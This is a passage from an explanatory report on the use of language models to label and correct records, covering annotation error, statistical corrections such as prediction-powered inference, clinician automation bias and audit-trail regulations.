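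The smoking study suggests how many shared errors can stay hidden. Rahman and colleagues divided most of the messages into a training set and a smaller evaluation set with the same mix of labels, so the share of wrong labels should be about the same in both. Yet the expert who reviewed disagreements found wrong labels for 8% of the evaluation messages and less than 0.5% of the training messages. At the evaluation set's rate, the reduced training set would have contained about 1,700 wrong labels, but the review found 102.

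The model disagreed with only 0.7% of the labels it was trained on. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that the annotators were rarely wrong, but more likely the model had learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors the model shares with the annotators, and that it can shift the reference standard towards the model's own answers.

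The scores are also consistent with the second concern. The table shows the average F1 across all 25 labels on the reduced test set, before and after the expert corrected it.

| Version of Llama 3 | Original test labels | Corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the messages | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Trained on all the training messages | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trained on the reduced set | 0.80 | 0.88 |
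| Trained on the reduced set with corrected labels | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The expert had reviewed the labels that the third version disputed, and that version gained the most. A more accurate model should gain more from better labels anyway, but the last two versions were equally accurate before the correction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that training on corrected labels may have caused some overfitting. The fourth version may also have gained less because nobody reviewed the labels that it alone disputed.

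A simple precaution is to mix the disputed entries with a random selection of undisputed ones, without telling the reviewer which are which. Reviewing the undisputed entries gives an idea of how many errors remain where the model agreed with a wrong label. Mixing also removes a hint that the labels are wrong. The expert in the smoking study did not see the model's answers, but anyone who knows that a model disputed every label under review has a reason to expect mistakes.

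### Reference standards prepared with a model's help

The bias can also enter earlier, if a model suggests labels while people are still preparing the reference standard, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the Wenzhou radiology study. This gives the model an advantage on errors that only it detects. Reviewers may also accept some of its wrong suggestions, and the model will later be scored as correct for repeating them.

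It is less clear how much this matters in practice. GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, but the related model GPT-4o-mini scored only 49% against them, compared with 66% for Google's Gemma 4. Correcting the formulas raised both scores by about the same amount. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4 itself was not tested.

It is safest for annotators to finish before they see any model's output. Brunello and colleagues did roughly this. Their reviewers corrected the formulas without seeing answers from the models that were later tested. If annotators need a model's help, that model should not be tested against the result. Researchers who revise a standard can report scores on both the old and new versions, as Rahman and colleagues did.

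### May a model replace a human annotator?

Because annotation is expensive, an office may want a model to do some of it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether that is justified. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator each agree with the others.

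Suppose three nurses label 100 entries as faulty or clean, and the test leaves out Nurse A to compare her labels and the model's with those of the other two nurses. Nurse A and the model agree with the other nurses equally well on 80 entries, Nurse A agrees better on 12, and the model agrees better on eight. Ties count for both, so Nurse A does at least as well as the model on 92% of entries, and the model does at least as well as her on 88%, which is four percentage points lower.

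The model can still beat Nurse A, because the test allows for a margin that reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set this margin at 20 points against experts, 15 against skilled annotators and 10 against crowd workers. The model wins if its shortfall is significantly smaller than the margin. Here the shortfall is 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5. With a margin of 20 points, the test statistic is (4 − 20) / 4.5, or about −3.6, and the model wins easily. With a margin of 10 points, it is about −1.3, which is not significant.

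The test repeats this for the other two nurses and corrects for multiple comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For high-stakes records, the margins seem backwards because they are largest where the model would replace experts. A model could therefore pass while doing clearly worse than a group of doctors. An office could choose a much smaller margin, but it would then need more annotated records. For high-stakes fields, Calderon and colleagues also suggest requiring the model to beat more than half of the annotators.

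The test depends on the annotators being good at the task, since weak ones are easier to beat. Calderon and colleagues warn that people could misuse it by using weak annotators, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

If only 1% of entries are faulty, a model that never flags anything will pass the test, because it will agree with the annotators on almost every entry. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for such unbalanced labels, and an office checking its records would need it.

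A pass also applies only to the task tested. Four models that rated images of skin lesions all passed on questions about colour but had trouble with the lesions' shape.

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures agreement before and after with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. By default, the model passes if the test shows that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. A model that never flagged anything should fail, because it would contradict the annotators on every error they agreed on.

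Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset combinations with the standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a test of persuasiveness.

Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one image dataset because its correct answers were known. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average human annotator passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

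Neither version can detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators. Omar and colleagues also advise against using their version when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement falls below 0.1. Even when agreement is good, passing means only that the model is about as useful as another annotator like the existing ones. That would have been a low standard at Johns Hopkins, where readers missed at least 43% of the patients they were looking for.

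### Using a model to find faulty labels

Disagreements between a model and human annotators are a poor basis for scoring the model, but they are a good place to look for human errors. In the smoking study's evaluation set, 53% of the disputed labels were wrong, compared with about 8% of all labels. An expert who read only the disputed messages would find wrong labels more than six times as fast as one who read messages at random. The model should not have trained on the labels it is checking, or it will repeat many of their errors.

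Brunello and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for datasets like FOLIO and MALLS. A model reads each sentence with its formula and says whether the formula is right, wrong, or the case is uncertain or ambiguous. Unless it judges the formula right, it also proposes its own. People then review the uncertain cases first, then the formulas judged wrong, and finally those judged right.

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
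|---|---|---|
| Share of formulas right at the start | 57.5% | 58% |
| Share to review for 90% accuracy, in random order | 76% | 76% |
| Share to review for 90% accuracy, with Gemma 4's help | 20% | 5% |

Only part of the saving comes from showing people where to look. Someone who reviews 5% of the MALLS formulas can correct at most 5% of them, which would raise accuracy from 58% to 63%. The rest of the gain comes from accepting Gemma 4's formulas before anyone has reviewed them. On FOLIO too, human review of 20% of the entries could raise accuracy to at most 77.5%. In effect, the procedure lets the model overwrite the dataset and then has people correct its riskiest changes.

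Brunello and colleagues also simulated the human reviewer as someone who never makes a mistake and corrects every error at once. Real reviewers would have to read more to reach 90%, and might never reach it if they were as unreliable as the annotators in the studies above.

Overwriting works in these datasets because so many of the formulas were already wrong. Gemma 4 also marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong. To test the procedure on cleaner data, Brunello and colleagues ran it on 213 formulas that instructors had validated. It introduced errors into up to 5% of them.

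They consider that damage limited, but it would be far too much for most records. In the invented archive, with its 1,000 errors, a false-change rate of 5% would spoil nearly 5,000 clean entries. An office could still use the model's labels to decide which entries people should review first, as long as it kept each original value until a person approved the change. It would also need to check a sample of the entries the model marked correct. In FOLIO and MALLS, such entries made up about half of the data, and up to 3% of them were wrong.

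## What can be concluded from data that people have checked only in part?

People can rarely check a whole archive. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of 1,000 patients in which four trained reviewers spent six months checking a short list of variables for 100 of them, and nobody checked the other 900.

A hospital can have a model label every patient's notes, for example by whether they mention a fall, and have people label a small sample of the same notes. It may then want to use these labels to count falls or compare sites. The accuracy of the count or comparison depends on which records the model gets wrong, as well as how many.

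### When accurate labels give a wrong answer

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom fell. The model never reports a fall that didn't happen. It finds 95 of the falls at Hospital A but only 70 at Hospital B, where staff use abbreviations it often misreads.

The model labels 98% of the patients correctly, and its kappa against the truth is 0.89. Yet in its labels, patients at Hospital A fall about a third more often. This difference is false, but it would be statistically significant in a standard test (p = 0.04), and more data would make it look more certain.

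The performance of real models can also vary between sites. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* tested three models for identifying a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries, and the performance of all three differed significantly between clinical sites.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show that the bias in a comparison of two groups equals the difference between the model's average errors in each group. Here the model's figure is 0.5 percentage points too low at Hospital A and 3 points too low at Hospital B, so it creates a false gap of 2.5 points. If it had missed 17 or 18 falls at each hospital, it would have made the same number of mistakes without creating a gap. Ludwig and colleagues also prove that a model's labels are safe for every analysis only if they are perfectly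 accurate.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient notes to see whether a new antibiotic caused more adverse reactions than an older drug. They measured the effect with a regression coefficient, whose true value was 1.0.

| Errors in the simulated labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of labels wrong at random | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 94% | 0.37 |
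| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 94% | 1.43 |

Random errors also distorted the result by making the drugs look more alike. But the least accurate labels gave the result closest to the truth. The labels that missed reactions to the new drug made it look much safer than it was.

Yang and Wang also had eight models relabel the texts from two published studies. In a trial of a reading programme for young children, human scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44, and the models' scores gave between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate. In a study of Russian state television, human labels showed that broadcasts linked officials with good economic news more than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

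### How often do model labels lead to a false conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured LLM hacking on a large scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*. In LLM hacking, the choice of model or prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. The term comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result.

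Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets of tweets, news articles, party manifestos and similar texts. Eighteen models, including GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each one with the human labels and again with each set of model labels.

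When the human labels showed no significant difference, labels from individual models still showed a difference in 26% to 33% of cases. In a separate comparison of remedies, uncorrected model labels, used alone or mixed with some human ones, had a false-positive risk of 30% to 38%, compared with the 5% that researchers normally allow. GPT-4o's labels also missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed another 4%.

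The 5% is only an approximate benchmark here. Both sets of labels describe the same texts, so a model that agreed perfectly with the human annotators would have no false positives. But some of the apparent false positives may be real differences that fell just short of significance in the human labels. The false-positive risk came close to 70% when the human result was just short of significance. When Baumann and colleagues accounted for uncertainty in the human results, their estimates stayed largely the same.

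They also removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than reading real records. The models are old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. But in tests that included GPT-5-mini, Ludwig and colleagues found that changing the model or prompt could alter the size and even the direction of an estimate.

Baumann and colleagues found no significant link between how much human annotators agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion from model labels. Passing Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test did not guarantee a sound conclusion either. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result with GPT-4o in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* Of the three labelling tasks they tested, the model agreed most with people on whether headlines treat global warming as a serious concern (kappa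 0.57), but its labels gave the wrong direction for the link between that view and words such as "expert" and "proven".

Being free to choose the model and prompt also makes it easy for researchers to cheat. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

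### Correcting a total with a checked sample

A random sample of human labels can remove this kind of bias. Suppose a model marks 12% of 10,000 patients as having had a drug reaction. People check a random 500 of the 10,000 patients. The model marked 13% of these 500, but people find that 10% had a reaction.

Let f be the model's label for a patient (1 for a reaction, 0 for none) and Y the true label. Across the whole archive,

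mean of Y = mean of f + mean of (Y − f)

The hospital knows that the mean of f for all 10,000 patients is 12%. It doesn't know the mean of Y − f for them, but the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of 10% − 13%, or −3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is therefore 12% − 3%, or 9%.

The human labels alone would give 10%. The corrected figure is lower because the model marked 13% of patients in the sample but 12% in the whole archive. This suggests that the sample probably contains, by chance, slightly too many patients with a reaction, and the correction allows for that.

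Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard error of this estimate:

SE = √(var(Y − f)/n + var(f)/N)

Here n is the number of checked patients (500) and N is the number of patients with a model label (10,000). The percentages alone are not enough to calculate it, because they don't show how many mistakes the model made. In the sample, the model marked 65 patients and people marked 50, but the model may have made 15 mistakes, all false alarms, or many more that partly cancelled out.

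Suppose the model made 35 mistakes, with 25 false alarms and 10 missed reactions. Then var(Y − f) is 35/500 − 0.03², or 0.0691, and var(f) is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.1056. The standard error is √(0.0691/500 + 0.1056/10,000), or about 1.2 percentage points.

| Basis of the estimate | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, 15 mistakes in the sample | 9% | 0.8 | 7.4% to 10.6% |
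| Corrected, 35 mistakes | 9% | 1.2 | 6.6% to 11.4% |
| Corrected, 55 mistakes | 9% | 1.5 | 6.0% to 12.0% |
| Human labels alone | 10% | 1.3 | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| Model labels alone, treated as true | 12% | 0.3 | 11.4% to 12.6% |

With 15 mistakes, the 500 checks are as informative as about 1,300 human labels without a model. With 35, they are as informative as about 600, and with 55 the hospital would do better to ignore the model. The model's labels alone give by far the narrowest interval, but only because the calculation assumes they are all correct.

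### What the correction assumes

Whoever chooses the sample must choose it at random, or at least know each record's chance of selection. If staff check only the notes that look odd, the model's error rate in those notes is a poor guide to its error rate in the rest.

Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, show why each record's chance of being checked matters. They had GPT-4.1 search 4,730 coroners' reports from England and Wales for child suicides, and it flagged 73. Three psychiatrists then judged all 73, along with a random 73 of the 4,657 reports it had not flagged. The model's classifications differed from the psychiatrists' on five of these 146 reports, giving a kappa of 0.93.

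The kappa is good evidence that the flags were right, but weak evidence about the total, because each unflagged report in this sample represents about 64 in the archive. If one of the five disagreements was a suicide that the model missed, the best estimate would be 64 missed cases, almost as many as it flagged. Even if none was, a sample of 73 can't rule out a miss rate of about 4%, or some 190 reports.

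The human labels must also be trustworthy. The Johns Hopkins nursing-home study showed that readers can overlook many of the cases they are looking for. If the people checking the 500 patients overlooked one reaction in five, the true share in the sample would be 12.5% and the right correction would give 11.5%, so the model's original 12% would be closer to the truth than the "corrected" 9%.

As in any test of a model, the hospital must also settle on the model and prompt before it draws the sample.

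Finally, the right correction depends on the question. In the example with two hospitals, adding the average error of 1.75 points to both would give the right total number of falls, but the false gap of 2.5 points would remain. To compare the hospitals, someone has to check a sample from each and correct each hospital's figure separately. For regressions, Ludwig and colleagues similarly estimate how the model's errors vary with the variable under study and subtract the result.

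### Three methods of correction

The calculation above is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced. Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. The newer method extends it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and requires no assumptions about the model's accuracy.

This basic version gives the model's labels full weight even when they are poor, which is why 55 mistakes made the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that depends on how useful the labels prove to be. In the example, the estimate becomes

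λ × 12% + (10% − λ × 13%)

A weight of 1 gives 9%, and a weight of 0 gives the human figure of 10%. With 55 mistakes, the best weight is about 0.4. This gives an estimate of 9.6% with a standard error of 1.2 points, slightly smaller than with human labels alone.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed, lets researchers check some kinds of record more often than others. They must know each record's chance of being checked, and no record may have a chance of zero. The method also trains a second program to predict the human label from the model's label and other information about the record. If g is that prediction and π the chance of a check, the method uses these values in the analysis:

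- for an unchecked record, g
- for a checked record, g + (Y − g)/π

Suppose the program gives a patient a 0.6 probability of a reaction, the patient had none, and the record has a 5% chance of being checked. If nobody checks the record, its value is 0.6. If someone does, its value is 0.6 − 0.6/0.05, or −11.4. That value makes no sense for one patient, but the average over the two possibilities is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × (−11.4) = 0, which is the true label. The errors therefore cancel out across many records.

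Egami and colleagues show why such a correction is worth the effort. In one of their simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Confidence-driven inference, from Gligorić and colleagues, uses the model's stated confidence to decide which records people should check. It learns from the first human labels how confidence relates to error, then sends people more of the records that the model probably got wrong. The final estimate corrects for this uneven selection and, like *PPI++*, gives less weight to unhelpful model labels.

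With 500 human labels, the method was as precise as using 30% to 319% more human labels without the model, depending on the task. A correction that used an ordinary random sample and gave the model full weight ranged from the equivalent of 17% fewer labels to 61% more. The method's advantage depends on the model's confidence being informative, as it was in these tasks. If it isn't, the interval should remain valid, but the effort of choosing which records to label may be wasted.

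### Is a correction better than human labels alone?

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels, including design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. With as few as 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced the false-positive risk to the intended 5%. Using the same number of human labels alone gave a risk of about 10%.

However, the corrections raised the risk of missing a real difference by up to 60 percentage points compared with an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest risk of a false positive for any given risk of missing or reversing a real difference. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20% with this approach, compared with 31% to 50% for the models without any human labels.

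Ludwig and colleagues reached a more favourable result. They repeatedly drew 5,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress and each time revealed the human labels for 250. The corrected 95% intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones often fell far short of that. The corrected estimates also had a smaller average error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, in every combination of topic, model and prompt.

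Both results can be right because the studies measured success differently. An estimate can move closer to the truth without becoming precise enough to be statistically significant. The number of human labels probably matters too. If a model is wrong about 5% of records, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of its mistakes, too few to learn much about where it goes wrong.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found that two debiasing methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that number, both beat human labels alone on average across four datasets. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than human labels alone, and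 the researchers could not explain why.

The basic form of prediction-powered inference can do much worse. In one test in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), with 100 human labels, its mean squared error was almost 350 times that of an estimate from the human labels alone. Much of the error seems to have come from the model's scores being on the wrong scale, since methods that rescaled them did far better. For a hospital with a few hundred checked records, a version that can give the model's scores less weight is therefore the safer choice.

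Medical studies often have errors in several variables. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) extends the approach to studies of how long patients go before an event, where reviewers may have checked one variable for some patients and another for others. The gains over using checked data alone again varied, depending on the variable and on how the reviewers divided their checks.

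### A right total does not make each record right

All these methods correct an average or a comparison but leave the records behind it unchanged. The hospital's corrected estimate is that 900 of its 10,000 patients had a drug reaction, but its database still marks 1,200. The hospital can't tell from the correction which marks to remove.

The number of wrong records is also larger than the difference of 300. If the model made 25 false alarms and missed 10 reactions in the sample of 500, the whole archive should contain about 500 false alarms and 200 missed reactions. These figures fit the corrected total, since 1,200 − 500 + 200 = 900. A researcher can report a rate of 9% with a suitable margin of error, but doctors who rely on the marks when choosing a drug would have the wrong information about some 700 patients.

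Design-based supervised learning shows the difference especially clearly, because it can give a patient with no reaction a value of −11.4, which nobody could enter in a medical record. Egami and colleagues list the need to classify individual documents among the situations their method doesn't cover.

The same limit applies when people check a sample only to measure accuracy. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) is a large dataset that language models and fixed rules extracted from hospital discharge summaries. Three doctors reviewed a sample of the models' output without correcting it, and found that between 92.2% and 99.8% of the items were right, depending on the section of the summary. Someone using the dataset can therefore estimate how many items in a section are wrong, but can't tell whether a particular patient's entry is wrong.

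Correcting the sample would help only the patients in it. In the drug-reaction example, the people who checked 500 records found 35 of the roughly 700 mistakes. To find the other 665 or so, someone would have to check the remaining records against the patients' notes.

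## Do human reviewers catch wrong corrections, and what must a record keep?

An office that can't check its whole archive can still have a person approve each change before it enters a record. This works only if the person rejects wrong changes, which automation bias and alert fatigue make less likely. Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and a corrector that is nearly always right probably encourages it. Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many warnings, most of them false, that they stop reading them properly and dismiss real ones too. A corrector that raises 15 false alerts for each real error, as GPT-4 did on head CT reports, probably encourages this.

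Most experiments on reviewers concern text or advice that a model generated, not corrections to existing records. The tasks are similar, since in both a person decides whether to keep what the model wrote. But someone reviewing a correction can also compare the new value with the old one, which may make some mistakes easier to notice.

### Doctors who signed AI-written discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight language model and then reviewed by a doctor. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

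The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts and removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added. But they caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. The two catch rates are clearly different, even allowing for the small numbers. The 95% Wilson intervals are 61% to 93% for unsupported statements and 13% to 48% for abbreviations.

Yesil's explanation is that doctors easily spot claims with no support in the chart but skim past a plausible expansion of an abbreviation. That seems likely, because a doctor who has just examined a child will notice a symptom the child never had. A wrong expansion replaces an abbreviation that really was in the notes, so nothing looks out of place. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate.

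The trial tested generated text, but expanding abbreviations was the part most like correcting a record, because the model replaces one form of an entry with another. The lower catch rate is therefore more relevant here.

None of the mistakes left in the doctors' final records was serious. But the trial had only 58 AI-assisted cases, so serious mistakes could still occur in up to about one in 20 such cases. The trial also took place in a single department.

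Reviewers can also remove correct information. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, with and without a model's drafts. The drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before the doctors edited them and 4.23 afterwards. Notes the doctors wrote without drafts scored 4.03.

Doctors vary widely in how often they correct AI-drafted notes. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, asked 141 users of AI scribes, which draft notes from a consultation, how many of the notes they corrected. Of these users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of them, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Some of those who corrected few notes may have had better software or simpler consultations. But 44% of the GPs reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and the survey couldn't count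 the errors they missed.

### What happens when the model is wrong?

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a randomised trial from April 2026 of doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received error-prone advice from a model answered correctly 76% of the time, compared with 90% in the control group. Ashoo adds that training made no difference to automation bias. The trial can't show this if every participant was trained, because it would have had no untrained group for comparison. It does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice.

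Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at when doctors give way. They built a system called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and displays passages from guidelines and a textbook as sources. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. The doctor chose an answer without help.
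2. The doctor saw CORA's answer and its sources, and rated whether each source supported that answer.
3. The doctor kept or changed the original answer.

Across 736 decisions, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported CORA's answer.

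| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors who saw apparent support for a wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. If reviewers treated the suggestions for the invented archive the same way, they would approve about 623 of the 810 right repairs and 646 of the 990 false changes, leaving the archive with slightly more errors than it had at the start.

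The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the study can't show that the sources caused the doctors to change their minds. Doctors rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that varies answer quality and source quality separately.

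They also report that the doctors did no better with CORA's help than CORA did alone. This matters to anyone who relies on approval as a safeguard, because these doctors' good decisions about the system's advice at best roughly offset their bad ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors working with an AI also did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A study of lung pathology found more favourable results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 observations while viewing a model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of these, and 12 of those 120 (10%) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

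This figure can't be compared directly with the dermatology one, because the pathologists might have got some of the 120 cases wrong anyway. But part of the difference probably comes from the evidence the reviewers saw. The pathologists had the tissue image, whereas the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had a written question and passages that the system had picked. Someone who approves a change to a record has evidence comparable to the pathologists' only if the office shows them the original document.

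### Which review designs help?

The obvious first step is to show the old value, the new value and the source side by side, because a reviewer who sees only "50 micrograms" can't tell that the model changed anything. None of these experiments compared reviewers who saw the old value with reviewers who didn't. Sources helped the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study accept good advice, but may also have made bad advice harder to resist. Explanations don't reliably protect reviewers from bad advice either. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

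Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact that makes the answer correct. They suggest testing systems that distinguish such passages from proof and require an explicit check before anyone revises an answer. For a record, the check could be a narrow question such as "Does this passage give the date of a thyroid blood test?", which is harder to answer without reading the passage than "Do you agree with this change?"

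In another design, reviewers give their own judgement before seeing the model's. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors rarely moved from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but were more susceptible to doing so when the model's output appeared early and with little help in interpreting it. This supports judging first, though the effect appeared only in a subset of cases. In the trial cited by *AI Consilium*, doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors all committed to an answer first but still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

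Judging first also leaves evidence of what the reviewer thought, even if the reviewer then accepts the model's correction. If a nurse answers "can't tell" for the invented patient's blank test date and then accepts the model's 12 February, the office can find that decision later and review it. The nurse's own answer would also show that the rest of the record doesn't supply the date.

This method takes longer, because the reviewer has to work out an answer instead of reading one. An office could limit it to doses, dates and other fields where a mistake could hurt someone. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, used a version of it when relabelling short texts for the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators judged the texts before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then audited random labels and some of those that differed from the model's output, and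 kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. That rule would suit records well, since it puts the burden of proof on the change. But Gao and colleagues did not test whether the design prevented mistakes.

An office can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors among the suggestions. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. A program might suggest changing a patient's correct age of 103 to 83 and log whether the reviewer rejects the change. If the reviewer accepts a planted change, the program must keep it out of the record.

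The planted errors also give an estimate of how many real ones got through. Suppose reviewers reject a share c of the planted false changes and R real suggestions, and that all R rejections are justified. The number of real false changes they accepted is then about

R × (1 − c) / c

With c at 90% and 891 rejections, this gives an estimate of 99 missed wrong corrections. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own. In the discharge trial, doctors caught 82% of unsupported additions but only 27% of abbreviation errors, or 24 of the 44 mistakes (55%) across the two kinds. An office would therefore need separate results for each kind of error, and enough planted errors to measure each rate. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50 planted errors, the true rate could still be from about 79% to 96%.

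None of the studies above tested planted errors or rotating reviewers. Rotation should help with tiredness, and it may also reveal that one reviewer accepts far more changes than the others. The CORA study is little guide to how someone reviews after approving changes all day, because its doctors needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions. But a new reviewer may know less about the patients, and a change that looks plausible to one doctor will often look plausible to the next. If two reviewers each accept one in ten false changes, both will accept a given false change 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and up to 10% if they miss the same ones.

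Review also has to continue after the software goes live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Some hospitals may have had one without reporting it. Staff in the US gained another way to report AI errors in August 2026, when the patient safety organisation ECRI began accepting them in its reporting network, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

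Reviewers also need to feel free to reject a correction. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If reviewers believe this, they have a reason to accept a doubtful change. Recording the reason for each rejection would at least give them something to cite in their defense.

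### What rules on records require

Any reviewer will miss some wrong changes, so the office must be able to undo them. Several sets of rules already require much of what an office needs to do this, but which ones apply depends on the record.

The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, covers records that the agency's other regulations require, such as those of drug manufacturers, but not hospital charts in general. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that logs the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. An electronically signed record must also show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval. In 2003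 guidance, the agency said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit trail requirement, but companies must still follow the underlying rules for each kind of record.

Clinical trials follow good clinical practice, an international standard whose latest version, ICH E6(R3), dates from January 2025. Changes to source records must be traceable, must not hide the original entry and must be explained where necessary. The log must show which person or computerised system made each correction. Each correction also needs a justification and support from source records made around the time of the original entry. A model could easily meet the attribution requirement, but an invented correction could never have the required support from source records.

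The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly every kind of personal data. Article 5 requires organisations to keep this data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed. An office that lets a model replace a patient's correct age with 83 therefore remains responsible for correcting the error.

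An office can rectify an entry and still keep the wrong value in its log, because a log entry stating that the record gave the age as 83 from June to August is accurate if the record did. The UK's data protection regulator gives the similar example of a misdiagnosis that doctors have since corrected, which can stay in the patient's notes because it explains the treatment the patient received. The office must make clear which value is current and protect the log as carefully as the record, since both contain the same personal information.

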